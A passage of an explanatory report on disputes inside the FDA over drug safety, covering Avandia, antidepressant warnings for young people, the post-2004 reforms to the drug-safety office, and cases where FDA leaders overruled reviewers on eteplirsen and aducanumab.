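| Serevent | Graham: close scrutiny | Kept it, with limits on use | Harmful for asthma alone, not with a steroid |
| Ketek | Ross: better safety data before approval | Approved it in 2004, then dropped two of three uses | Liver failure, some of it fatal |
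| Avandia, heart failure | Johann-Liang: boxed warning | Added one in 2007 | Trials confirmed the risk |
| Avandia, heart attacks | Graham: withdrawal | Restricted it in 2010, relented from 2013 | Unresolved |
| Antidepressants in children | Mosholder: discourage most of them | Added a boxed warning to all in 2004 | Risk confirmed; effect of the warning disputed |

Later evidence supports the dissenters about the harm in 11 of the table's 13 rows, but it supports their proposed remedy less often. A drug can cause the harm a reviewer feared and still belong on the market, as may be true of Arava.

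### Avandia and heart attacks

The FDA had an early chance to settle whether Avandia, a diabetes drug, caused heart attacks. The medical reviewer who recommended approving it in 1999 noticed that patients gained weight and their cholesterol worsened. He wanted a study of its long-term effects on the heart as a condition of approval, according to the House Oversight Committee's *FDA's Role in the Evaluation of Avandia's Safety* (2009). The FDA and the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, instead agreed on a trial of how well the drug controlled blood sugar. European regulators did require a heart trial, called RECORD, but it was too small to give a firm answer.

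In October 2005 GlaxoSmithKline told the FDA that its own analysis linked Avandia to conditions involving reduced blood supply to the heart, a category that includes heart attacks. The company handed over the analysis 11 months later, with a second study that found no increase in risk.

The public learned of the problem in May 2007, when Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis combining the results of 42 trials. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on Avandia as on other treatments, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. That result rested on only 158 heart attacks, 86 of them in patients on Avandia, and most of the trials were not designed to count heart attacks. Classifying a few cases differently could have made the interval include 1, the value at which the odds are equal.

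At a joint meeting of two advisory committees on 30 July, the drug-safety office and the new-drug office aired a dispute that Pink Sheet's *CDER Offices Go Public With “Fundamental Disagreement” Over Avandia* called embarrassing for the agency. Graham argued for withdrawing Avandia. All but one of the committee members voted to keep it on sale, but they recommended new warnings.

Robert Meyer, a senior official on the new-drug side, said afterwards that the long trials had not been designed to answer the question about heart attacks. He said things would have been different "if we had the foresight eight years ago", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Avandia Survives* (2007). The FDA's own reviewer had seen eight years earlier that the agency would need a study designed to answer it, and he was right about that whether or not the drug caused heart attacks.

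In 2010 Graham published a comparison of 227,571 older patients who had started either Avandia or Actos, a similar drug. Those on Avandia had 27% more strokes, 25% more heart failure and 14% more deaths. They had only 6% more heart attacks, a difference that could be due to chance. His data were a good reason to prefer Actos, but did little to confirm the heart attack risk that had started the dispute. Confounding may also explain some of the differences between the groups.

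That September, the FDA restricted Avandia to people already taking it and people who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, including Actos. European regulators suspended it. American prescriptions fell from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012, according to CardioExchange's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013).

The FDA also had GlaxoSmithKline commission a re-examination of RECORD, a trial that had compared Avandia with older diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients and found no overall increase in deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease. Patients and doctors in the trial knew who was taking what, and this could have influenced which events they reported. Specialists at Duke University reviewed the records without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and in 2013 they confirmed the original result.

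Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, rejected both the trial and the re-examination. He argued that Duke's institute was unreliable because it depended on industry money, and he brought up a disgraced Duke researcher who had no connection with the institute. His superiors answered that they "encourage, even cherish, scientific debate" but found his language insulting. Another reviewer made the more important objection that Marciniak was not really blinded, because he had hidden the treatment details in the case files himself and then judged the same files.

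The agency's own reviewers accepted Duke's findings but thought that re-examination could not fix RECORD's design. An updated FDA meta-analysis still suggested some extra risk, but the evidence was far from conclusive. Nissen complained that the FDA had picked the 2013 advisory panel to "whitewash" its record. By CardioExchange's rough count, 16 of the 2010 panel's 33 members did not return, and most of those 16 had voted to restrict or withdraw the drug.

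The FDA announced in November 2013 that it would lift the restrictions, and it ended the last special requirements in 2015. Neither the 2010 restrictions nor their removal settled whether Graham was right. RECORD's estimate for heart attacks alone was 1.14, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which is compatible with both no added risk and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski reported. The question drew less attention over time, partly because so few people still took the drug.

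### Did the antidepressant warning cost lives?

Andrew Mosholder's main finding has held up. The analysis the FDA eventually published, of 24 trials with more than 4,400 children, put the relative risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour at 1.95 (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98).

The agency then pooled 372 trials with 99,231 adults. Among those under 25, the odds of a suicide attempt were 2.3 times as high on the drugs. The drugs had no net effect on this risk between 25 and 64, and seemed to lower it in people 65 and over. In 2007 the FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults up to 24.

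Critics now say that the warning did more harm than the drugs. Khan, Arora and Prasad make a strong version of this case in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026). They argue that doctors feared lawsuits if a young patient on an antidepressant died, so they diagnosed depression less often and left more of it untreated. They estimate that this caused 2,365 extra deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults, and want the FDA to move the information to a less prominent part of the label. They also say, wrongly, that the original data were not statistically significant, but the whole confidence interval lies above 1.

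The evidence is better for the first half of their argument, that treatment fell. Stephen Soumerai of Harvard and his colleagues reviewed 34 studies in 2024, The Hospitalist reported. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* says that antidepressant treatment and use fell by 20% to 50% in seven of them. The review also found that fewer than 5% of young patients received the recommended monitoring, the same as before the warning, even though the warning was meant to make doctors watch them closely.

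The second half, that less treatment led to more suicides, is much weaker. Mosholder came out of retirement to dispute it, along with two other former FDA scientists, Tarek Hammad and Marc Stone. All three have a stake in the matter because Mosholder and Hammad supplied the research behind the warning and Stone led the later analysis of adults. But the figures in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) come from public death records, so anyone can check them.

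| Suicide rate relative to 2004 | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 10–14 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Girls 15–19 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Boys 10–14 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 2.17 | 1.41 |
| Boys 15–19 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.07 |

Antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by about 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007. Suicides fell in all four groups during those years, though they should have risen if the drop in prescribing had been causing them. Prescribing was back to its 2004 level by 2011. The steepest increases in suicide came after that, while doctors were prescribing more antidepressants than ever.

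Stone and colleagues make the early fall look larger than it was by measuring from 2004, when the rate for girls was unusually high. The rate for girls aged 10 to 14 was almost the same in 2007 as in 2003. Still, an unchanged rate is not evidence of thousands of extra deaths.

They also doubt that the warning caused the whole drop in prescribing. Prescribing fell in every age group up to 54, while popular brands were losing their patents and companies were cutting promotion by about 35%. An influential 2007 study linked a fall in prescriptions to a rise in suicides, but the suicides rose in 2004, the year before prescriptions fell. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry had already criticized this literature in *Duty to Warn* (2020). They judged that one study clearing Prozac in young people used a measure of suicidality that was probably invalid.

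Both sides cite Europe, where labels advise against treating depression in under-18s with these drugs. That advice is stricter than the American warning, and suicides among European 15- to 19-year-olds fell from 2011 to 2022. Khan's team replied, in a piece published by the Cato Institute, that European labels give this advice without a boxed warning, which is roughly what the team proposes. The comparison shows that strict labeling can coincide with falling suicides, but it can't isolate the effect of a boxed warning.

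Mosholder was right that the drugs raised the combined measure of suicidal thoughts and attempts, but nobody can say with confidence whether the warning prevented deaths, caused them or did neither. Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, reviews 13 studies, mostly of individual patients' data, and finds a protective effect in adults overall and no increase in completed suicides among the young. Pies also points out that most company trials exclude people who are actively suicidal, and that counting thoughts and attempts together obscures the most serious risk.

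Pink Sheet's *FDA May Revisit Antidepressant “Black Box” Suicidality Warning* reported that the FDA said it would watch whether falling antidepressant prescriptions were linked to adolescent suicides. The agency has kept the boxed warning and does not appear to have answered the latest call to remove it. Khan and colleagues quote a defence of the warning as the FDA's response, but it came from Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, none of whom still works at the agency.

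For now, regulators look unlikely to retreat from their warnings about suicidal thoughts. The FDA's parent department announced a plan to curb psychiatric overprescribing in May 2026 (HHS (2026)). In October the British regulator decided to add a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts to patient leaflets. It said it wanted to make existing warnings clearer, not to discourage use (MHRA (2026)).

### Why the score is not a hit rate

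The scorecard includes only cases that became known, and a dissenter usually becomes known when a drug turns out badly. Its figure of about 85% therefore probably overstates how often FDA dissenters are right.

Suppose that FDA staff raise 100 serious objections, of which 20 are correct. Journalists and senators learn of half of the correct ones, because patients are dying, but only one in 40 of the mistaken ones. The public record will then contain ten correct objections and two mistaken ones. That makes 83% of the recorded objections correct, which matches Graham's score, even though the staff were right only 20% of the time. The real share of correct objections could be much higher than 20%, but the public record would look much the same.

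Graham's count avoids part of this problem because he gave a total for his whole career, not just his successes. But whether a drug was withdrawn is a weak test of whether he was right about it. He said his own research got Rezulin off the market, so that withdrawal was partly a result of his recommendation and not an independent check on it. Companies also withdraw drugs to escape lawsuits or because sales have collapsed. Nor does staying on sale show that a drug is safe. On 29 September 2004, the day before Merck withdrew it, Vioxx would have counted as one of Graham's failures.

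Warnings that the FDA never issued are even harder to judge. When managers rightly talk a reviewer out of a false alarm, there is no scandal or hearing, and usually no document that an outsider would think to request. If the reviewer was right and the drug does cause a common problem such as heart attacks, the extra cases go unnoticed among all the others. Mistaken warnings are easier to find once they are on a label. In 2016 the FDA removed a boxed warning about psychiatric reactions from the label of the antidepressant Wellbutrin after a large trial found no added risk. In January 2026 it asked companies to delete suicide warnings from the labels of weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Wants Suicide Warning Removed From Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026). But these reversals are evidence of mistakes in the agency's decisions, and don't show how often its dissenters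 are wrong.

### What would give a real rate?

A researcher would need every written safety recommendation from a fixed period, including those unknown outside the FDA. For each one, the records would have to show what the author proposed, how strong the evidence was at the time, and what the new-drug office decided and why. After perhaps ten years, independent experts could judge whether the harm was real and whether the proposed remedy would have left patients better off. The experts should not know who wrote the recommendation or who won the argument.

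The managers' decisions need the same scrutiny. If safety staff were right in 40% of disputes, the officials who overruled them would have been wrong in those same cases. Staff with that record would still be worth listening to, because a 40% chance of a lethal side effect can easily justify a warning. The experts would also have to look at harmful drugs that nobody objected to, since a safety office that rarely objects could be right almost every time it does and still miss most of the dangers.

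About 100 disputes would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often the dissenters were right. Safety staff were writing several times that many consults a year in 2004, but the FDA kept no usable record of their recommendations before it began building its tracking system in 2007. No one appears to have published figures from that system on how often the recommendations proved right.

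## Did the reforms after 2004 give safety staff more power?

Between 2005 and 2010, Congress and the FDA changed much of the system that Graham had criticised. The agency gained strong new powers over drug companies, and the drug-safety office gained staff, money and rank. But the new-drug office still made nearly all the decisions about drugs already on sale, and the drug centre's director still made the final decision in disputes within the centre.

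### A board, a promotion and a diagnosis

Graham had complained that the officials who approved drugs also judged whether those drugs were doing harm. In February 2005 the FDA responded by setting up a Drug Safety Oversight Board to oversee how the drug centre handled important safety problems. The board had 31 members and had met nine times by June 2006, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Moving Target* (2007). It mostly discussed information sheets for patients, public health advisories and better ways to communicate risk.

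Managers had described the board as a place to settle internal disputes about drug safety. But most of its members were FDA staff, including officials from both offices, and it could only make recommendations to the drug centre's director. FDA's *MOU 225-22-014*, a later agreement with the National Institutes of Health, describes the board as a forum that meets periodically to discuss selected safety issues.

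In a May 2006 reorganisation, the FDA raised the drug-safety office to the same level as the new-drug office, so the safety office's head began reporting directly to the centre's director.

That September the Institute of Medicine published a review that the FDA had commissioned after Vioxx. The Institute's staff and committee members had spoken confidentially with more than 30 current FDA employees. In the chapter on the drug centre, *A Culture of Safety* (2007), the committee called the imbalance in authority, formal role and resources between the offices a major obstacle to a healthy culture. It also suspected that managers wrote new procedures because this was easier than learning to handle dissent.

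The committee recommended that the two offices share the power to take safety action after approval, and that a member of the safety office join the review team for every new drug, according to a summary by the National Academies. Sharing authority was the main structural change it proposed, and would have prevented the new-drug office from rejecting a safety recommendation on its own.

The committee also wanted the FDA's commissioner to serve a six-year term and be removable only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Over the previous three decades, commissioners had served 2.5 years on average, and acting commissioners had often served between them. Congress adopted neither the fixed term nor joint authority.

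### More power over companies

The *Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007* did give the FDA powers it had lacked during the Vioxx dispute. The agency no longer has to bargain indefinitely over a label. When it learns of a serious new risk, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label should not change. The two sides then have up to 30 days to agree. Within another 15 days the FDA can order a change, which the company has 15 days to submit. The process takes up to 90 days, unless the FDA extends the talks or the company appeals. By comparison, the Vioxx label changed 14 months after the advisory committee discussed the heart risk.

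The FDA can also require a company to study a serious risk after approval, but only if the agency first concludes that adverse event reports and its own data system are not enough to assess the risk. It can require a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough. For a drug already on sale, it also needs new safety information. VIGOR would have supplied that information, so under these rules the FDA could have tried to order the trial of heart risk that nobody ran.

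For drugs with serious risks, the agency can require a **risk evaluation and mitigation strategy**, a binding safety plan that can limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug.

A company that keeps breaking these rules after a written notice faces a fine of $250,000 for the first 30 days. The fine doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period, and the total cannot exceed $10 million. Reaching that limit would take almost a year, and $10 million is a small sum for the maker of a widely used drug. The bigger threat is that the company is not allowed to sell the drug while it is in violation.

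Congress also tried to reduce the FDA's dependence on voluntary reports. It told the agency to build a system for analysing electronic health records and insurance claims, with data on 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The system, which the FDA called Sentinel, lets safety staff look for a suspected harm across many patients without waiting for doctors to notice and report it. The agency's spending on outside data rose from about $5 million in fiscal year 2007 to $28 million in 2008, according to GAO.

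All these powers belong to the FDA as a whole. The agency must consult both offices about a restricted-use plan, but this does not give either office a veto. Only officials ranked at least as high as those who can approve a drug, such as division directors, may order studies, label changes or safety plans. The drug centre could have given this power to a senior safety official under that clause, but left it with the new-drug office.

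With Bextra, for example, the new-drug office took five months to accept the safety staff's advice, and the FDA then took about four more to announce the drug's new label. Had the 2007 act been in force, it could have shortened the second delay but not the first.

### Three rules for staff who disagree

The 2007 act also contains three less noticed rules that protect dissenting staff.

One reform requires the FDA, when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, to publish the documents behind the approval within 30 days. These must include a summary of disagreements within the review team and how officials resolved them. A director who disagrees with that summary must write a separate review or an addendum. Outsiders can therefore see that a director has overridden the reviewers, but only after the drug is approved.

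Under another rule, a scientific review of an application counts as the reviewer's own, and neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it once it is final. A manager can still press a reviewer to soften a draft, as may have happened to Ross over Ketek.

Both rules apply only to applications, not to consults about drugs already on sale, the kind of document at issue in the disputes over Arava and antidepressants. They also do not stop a manager from cutting slides from a talk, as Graham said one had done over Lotronex.

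Under the third rule, Graham's managers could have delayed his Lancet paper for a month but could not have blocked it. The rule covers papers, posters, abstracts and other published writing by FDA staff. Authors who need clearance must submit their work at least 30 days before sending it to a journal or presenting it. Managers then have 30 days to clear it, either as written or on condition of specified changes. If they have not cleared it by then, the author may go ahead with a disclaimer, though other legal limits, such as those on trade secrets, still apply.

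### From "equal weight" to "equal voice"

In June 2008 the heads of the two offices signed FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement*, which came close to giving the offices joint authority. The offices' views were to have "equal weight" in significant safety decisions, and joint teams would handle each problem. If the two heads could not agree, the question would go to the centre's director with a full record of both positions.

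But the agreement did not formally bind the FDA and would lapse after a year unless renewed. The agency extended it to June 2010. Throughout, the new-drug office kept the legal authority to act in most cases. The FDA told GAO that this office had the broadest expertise in weighing a drug's risks against its benefits.

The lasting policy, issued in September 2010 as "Equal Voice", promised less. It gave every discipline equal time but not equal weight, according to Pink Sheet's *CDER "Equal Voice" Policy Does Not Mean Equal Weight In Decision-Making*. The current version, FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025), still lets the decision-maker give some disciplines more weight than others. The agency revised it in August 2025 solely to comply with a presidential order against diversity programmes.

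The policy addresses the "black hole" into which safety advice used to disappear. Decision-makers who reject a discipline's view must explain why and give dissenters enough notice to raise the matter with more senior officials. They must also write a memo explaining how they considered differing opinions. The policy aims for "alignment", meaning that everyone supports the decision, including people who would have chosen differently.

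This arrangement works better for an office than for an individual. People who represent a discipline are expected to work through their own managers to make sure their position is consistent with that discipline's policies. A safety evaluator whose director disagrees, as happened over Arava, must therefore first win the dispute within their own office.

In 2009, GAO examined the early results of the reforms and followed up on its own four recommendations from 2006. It interviewed 52 experienced non-managers, 22 from the new-drug office and 30 from the safety office. Several safety staff said they now consistently received replies to their consults. Of the 52, 39 thought the safety office had gained influence since 2006, but they disagreed about how much. Fourteen of the 22 new-drug staff called the safety office an equal partner, while 17 of the 30 safety staff said the new-drug office's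 view still carried more weight. GAO warned that these answers could not be generalized to all employees.

| What GAO had recommended | Position in late 2009 |
|---|---|
| Finish the policy on major safety decisions | The FDA dropped it, saying the joint teams had made it unnecessary |
| Clarify the safety office's role at advisory committees | Organisers had to ask the new-drug division whether to involve the safety office; no rule gave safety staff a right to present |
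| Track safety recommendations and what followed | A database held 394 open safety issues but could not summarise the recommendations or show whether anyone had followed them |
| Make the dispute procedure more independent | The drug centre's director still controlled it |

### A transfer that stopped at drug names

The 2008 agreement had also named three areas in which the safety office would eventually make final decisions: companies' proposed brand names for new drugs, observational studies of harm, and studies of medication errors.

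In April 2009 the office took over decisions on brand names. It can reject a name that doctors or pharmacists might confuse with another drug's. These reviews prevent accidents, but they take place before approval and have user-fee deadlines. The staff who did them estimated that the reviews and similar duties took about 90% of their time, leaving little for reports of errors with drugs already on sale.

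The two other transfers had no timetable. In November 2009 GAO recommended a plan with dates and the necessary resources. The FDA agreed that a plan was desirable but said the timing would depend on funding and recruitment, in a reply quoted in *GAO Finds Continued Need for FDA Drug Postmarket Safety Oversight Improvement* (Wolszon, 2009). GAO answered that a timetable would help the agency identify and secure the money and staff it needed.

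Part of the FDA's difficulty was a real shortage of trained safety staff. Since the start of fiscal year 2008, the safety office had grown from 114 staff to 193, while the new-drug office had grown from 736 to 928. A contractor estimated that the safety office would need 453 staff by 2011, although it admitted that its figures were not statistically valid. Each safety evaluator received about 44 adverse event reports a day, and some said they could not review them all. New recruits could need three years of training before working independently.

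But a lack of staff does not fully explain why the safety office had less say than the new-drug office in decisions about drugs already on sale. The FDA estimated from 2004 data that the safety office spent 91% of its time on these drugs, while the new-drug office spent 11%. If those shares still held in 2009, the safety office had the equivalent of about 176 people working on them, and the new-drug office had about 102.

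In 2012 the FDA told GAO that later changes had made its recommendation outdated, and GAO lists it as "Closed – Not Implemented". The FDA argued that the safety office now coordinated the management of safety problems, helped prioritize them, played a central role in writing public warnings and led the use of Sentinel. These were substantial gains in influence, but among the FDA's examples, the office had final authority only over drug names.

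The office has had its current structure since December 2018. One branch handles medication errors and risk management, and the other monitors adverse events and runs epidemiological studies. The office-wide duties listed in the FDA's staff manual include assessing risks before and after approval, developing policy, training staff and arranging access to large health databases. They do not include ordering a label change or withdrawing a drug.

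### How to file a differing professional opinion

The drug centre's special procedure for serious disagreements began as a pilot on 4 November 2004, two weeks before Graham testified. FDA's *Documenting Differing Professional Opinions and Dispute Resolution* (2004) allowed any employee of the centre to object to an action or a failure to act that might seriously harm public health. The current procedure is similar, and the FDA reserves it for urgent cases. In other disputes, staff appeal to one level of management after another.

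| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a written case | Any employee of the drug centre | None |
| Decide whether the matter is serious enough | The centre's ombuds, an official who handles complaints, in consultation with the director | 5 working days |
| Appoint a panel | The director picks the chair, who picks the other members | 5 working days |
| Recommend what to do | The panel | 35 working days |
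| Decide, with written reasons | The director or a delegate | 5 working days |

The process can take ten weeks. The employee must describe the disagreement, the danger to public health and why ordinary appeals would not work. The employee may also suggest at least three candidates for the panel, one of whom should be chosen. An employee who loses has ten days to appeal to the commissioner's office, but can argue only that the hearing was inadequate or that officials broke the rules.

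The appeal cannot rely on new information, and the FDA counts a new analysis of old data as new information. A safety epidemiologist who reanalyses a trial must therefore take the result back to the original decision-maker. The procedure also closes once the centre's director has made a decision, so staff cannot use it to challenge the director's overrides.

In 2006, GAO objected that the director helped decide whether to hear a dispute, chose the panel's chair and then made the final decision. The director still does all three. The 2004 and 2025 documents make almost the same promise, that the centre is "absolutely committed" to protecting dissenters from retaliation, but neither sets a penalty for a manager who retaliates.

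Nobody had used the procedure by July 2009. The ombudsman said this was because his office settled disputes before they became formal, but GAO's interviews give little support to this. Of the 52 staff interviewed, 13 had disagreed with the FDA on something they thought could seriously affect public health. Asked why they had not filed, seven said they preferred to put their opinion in writing, six had not heard of the procedure and three doubted its fairness. None chose the answer that they preferred to talk to the ombudsman. In 2007 the centre had asked staff why nobody used the procedure. Few replied, and managers concluded that staff did not feel strongly about it.

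A written memo was a reasonable choice because an FDA regulation already let employees put their views in the official file. A memo leaves evidence for a later investigation, but it doesn't require anyone to make a decision. Some disputes have reached the agency's most senior officials since 2016, but GAO's 2009 check appears to be the last published count for this procedure.

Companies have a better forum for their objections than safety staff do. Under the 2007 act, a company that objects to the terms of a safety plan for a drug on sale can ask for a hearing before the Drug Safety Oversight Board. The board must hear both sides, and no FDA employee who reviewed the drug may take part. The agency must publish a transcript and the board's recommendation. The FDA still makes the final decision, but it must do so publicly. Congress could have given safety staff the same kind of hearing.

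### The safety centre that Congress did not create

The most radical proposal was a separate safety centre with its own power to act. Its supporters included Public Citizen, the magazine publisher Consumers Union and Graham's co-author Wayne Ray. Grassley and Senator Christopher Dodd backed a bill for a separate safety office within the FDA, while Senators Michael Enzi and Edward Kennedy introduced a rival bill based on risk plans for drugs, according to Formulary Watch's *FDA proposes changes ensure drug safety*. The 2007 act followed the Enzi-Kennedy approach. The Institute of Medicine's committee had said a separate centre might become necessary if the reforms it recommended fell short, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

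The case for a separate centre begins with the principle that people should not judge their own decisions. An official who withdraws a drug soon after approving it may appear to be admitting a mistake, whereas a separate centre would have no approval to defend. The centre could also send its own staff to advisory committees and issue warnings without another office's consent.

An independent safety centre would also protect staff time for safety work, because it would handle no applications. Several reviewers in the new-drug office told GAO in 2009 that they put applications with deadlines ahead of safety work on older drugs. Some could not fully review the regular safety reports that companies sent in.

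The best argument against a separate centre is that a body blamed only for harm has little reason to count benefits. In the earlier painkiller example, the drug-safety office would act if the chance of harm exceeded 10%. A separate centre that valued the drug's benefits only a tenth as highly would act at 1%, and it would restrict many useful drugs on weak evidence.

Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the centre to weigh benefits too. But the centre would then need specialists in every disease, duplicating the new-drug office's expertise when the safety office was already struggling to hire. The two bodies could also contradict each other, because companies keep applying for new uses of drugs already on sale. This can happen even within one organisation. The FDA approved a new Propulsid tablet while a task force was considering whether to withdraw the drug.

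Creating a separate safety centre would not have helped all the dissenters either. Managers in the safety office itself had opposed Graham, Mosholder and the staff who wanted Arava withdrawn, so a separate centre run by the same people might have reached the same decisions. Misbin and the medical officer who opposed Propulsid worked in the new-drug office and would have remained outside it.

Joint authority was therefore the better proposal. It would have ended the new-drug office's power to reject safety advice on its own, while keeping both kinds of expertise in the decision. The FDA adopted it only in a nonbinding agreement and then replaced "equal weight" with "equal voice". Binding joint authority would need a short deadline for settling disagreements, because a drug stays on sale under its old label until the two offices agree.

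## What happens when FDA leaders overrule their own reviewers?

In 2004, safety staff often lost because nobody answered their advice or because managers kept it from the decision-makers. In the disputes below, a senior official knew of the reviewers' objections and overruled them. These overrides are easier to study because the 2007 act requires the FDA to publish internal disagreements when it approves a new drug. In the three best-known cases, reviewers objected mainly that the company had not shown its drug worked, rather than that it was dangerous.

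| Drug and disease | Who opposed approval | Who decided | Outside committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen (2016), Duchenne muscular dystrophy | The review team and the head of the new-drug office | Janet Woodcock, head of the drug centre | 7 to 6 against |
| Aducanumab (2021), Alzheimer's disease | The FDA's statisticians | Leaders of the neuroscience office, the new-drug office and the drug centre | 10 against, 1 uncertain |
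| Elevidys (2023 and 2024), Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Reviewers in the biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies | Peter Marks, head of that centre | 8 to 6 in favour (2023) |

All three first reached the market through **accelerated approval**, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a **surrogate endpoint**, such as a laboratory measurement, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another study to confirm the benefit.

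### Eteplirsen: three parts in a thousand

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk and die early of heart or lung failure. The drug eteplirsen makes cells skip a faulty stretch of genetic instructions so they can produce a shortened dystrophin. It suits about 13% of patients.

The first trial by its maker, Sarepta, had 12 boys, four of them on placebo. A 2013 article reported that the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin had risen to 23% of normal, which raised great hopes among families. But that method counted a fibre as positive if it contained any dystrophin. After 180 weeks, about 17% of fibres were positive, yet by a second measure the boys averaged only 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin. Most of the comparison samples came from other boys, so some of that dystrophin may have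 been there before treatment.

The FDA then asked for measurements from another trial. Among 12 boys, the average gain after 48 weeks was between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal amount, which was statistically significant but very small. Ellis Unger, who ran the part of the new-drug office that would normally have made the decision, argued in *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016) that nothing linked so small a gain to any benefit. He thought a boy would need at least 10% of the normal amount, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

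Woodcock rejected that threshold. She told the advisory committee that the FDA worked hard to avoid approving drugs that fail but gave little thought to the opposite mistake of rejecting drugs that work. Graham had made the opposite complaint in 2004, that any doubt about harm counted in a drug's favour. Woodcock also stressed that the disease was fatal, that no other treatment existed and that the drug had been relatively safe, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*.

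Mistakenly approving a drug can also do harm. In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016), Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, pointed out that boys might need a permanent catheter for the weekly infusions, and that approval on weak evidence could discourage companies from developing better drugs. She also thought the dose was probably too low. The review team had recommended testing at least 200 mg per kilogram a week, while Sarepta proposed to sell the drug at a dose of 30 mg per kilogram.

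The size of these harms determines how much evidence an approval needs. Suppose, for illustration, that eteplirsen would give a boy 24 extra months of walking if it worked, and that taking a useless drug is as bad as losing three months of walking. Approval is then worthwhile if the chance that the drug works exceeds 3/(3 + 24), or about 11%. If damage to later research raises the harm of approving a useless drug to 24 months, the chance must exceed 50%.

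### An appeal with no ruling on the science

Unger appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. A board chaired by Borio first examined how Woodcock had reached her decision. Woodcock admitted that she had leaned towards approval since 2014. She had brought the reviewers to between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. On 4 May 2016 she told them she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews. One reviewer told the board that the team was never sure whether it was discussing science, policy or politics.

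The board found that Unger had been able to make his case, as he conceded. But it called Woodcock's early involvement "troubling" and feared that her involvement had discouraged debate. The anonymous reviewer knew the dystrophin research well but had not commented on Woodcock's use of it, believing that she had already decided.

Woodcock had also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" because, without approval, it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. That may have been true, but Sarepta's finances were not evidence that eteplirsen worked.

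The board's rules limited it to procedure. Nobody had formally reviewed Unger's scientific objection, and only Woodcock, a party to the dispute, had ruled on it. The board therefore urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. He did neither and deferred to Woodcock on 16 September, saying he lacked the technical expertise and concluding that she had not given in to pressure, BioPharma Dive reported. He later said he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products, according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

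The FDA approved eteplirsen three days later, and Sarepta put the average price at $300,000 per patient (Brennan, 2016, *Sarepta Wins Controversial FDA Approval for First DMD Drug*). The agency said it could begin withdrawing the drug if the required study failed. But that study only compares doses, BioPharma Dive reported in 2025. If a higher dose works no better, that could mean both doses work or neither does.

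The approval also made the next one harder to refuse. Sarepta soon applied to sell golodirsen, a similar drug for other patients. Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that this time Unger also objected to the possible harm, citing infections and kidney damage. The FDA refused at first, but Peter Stein, by then head of the new-drug office, granted Sarepta's appeal, and golodirsen went on sale in late 2019.

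In 2025, golodirsen and a third drug, casimersen, missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial. Sarepta still asked the FDA to convert both to full approval, and a decision is due by 28 February 2027, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Accepts sNDAs for Sarepta's AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026).

### Aducanumab: one good trial out of two

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With later data added, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

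The FDA's statistical reviewer objected that Biogen was explaining away the failed trial after seeing its results. The neuroscience office, which had worked closely with the company, found the successful trial persuasive. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, with the statistician's dissent in an appendix. In November 2020 the committee voted overwhelmingly against accepting the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

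Seven months later, the FDA approved aducanumab on a different basis, its effect on amyloid. FDA leaders argued that across several similar drugs, the more amyloid a drug removed, the more it seemed to slow decline. The agency had not asked the committee about this argument. The head of the statistics office still opposed approval, and three committee members resigned afterward.

This dispute was also mainly about benefit, but the drug did considerable harm. About 35% of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, usually visible only on scans, compared with 3% on placebo. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in trials, and Biogen abandoned it in January 2024.

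A related drug, lecanemab, has since slowed decline by 27% in a large trial. This supports the leaders' theory about amyloid, though the benefit was small. The trial does not resolve Biogen's contradictory results for aducanumab, and the statisticians were right that the drug remained unproven.

### Elevidys: two overrides and two deaths

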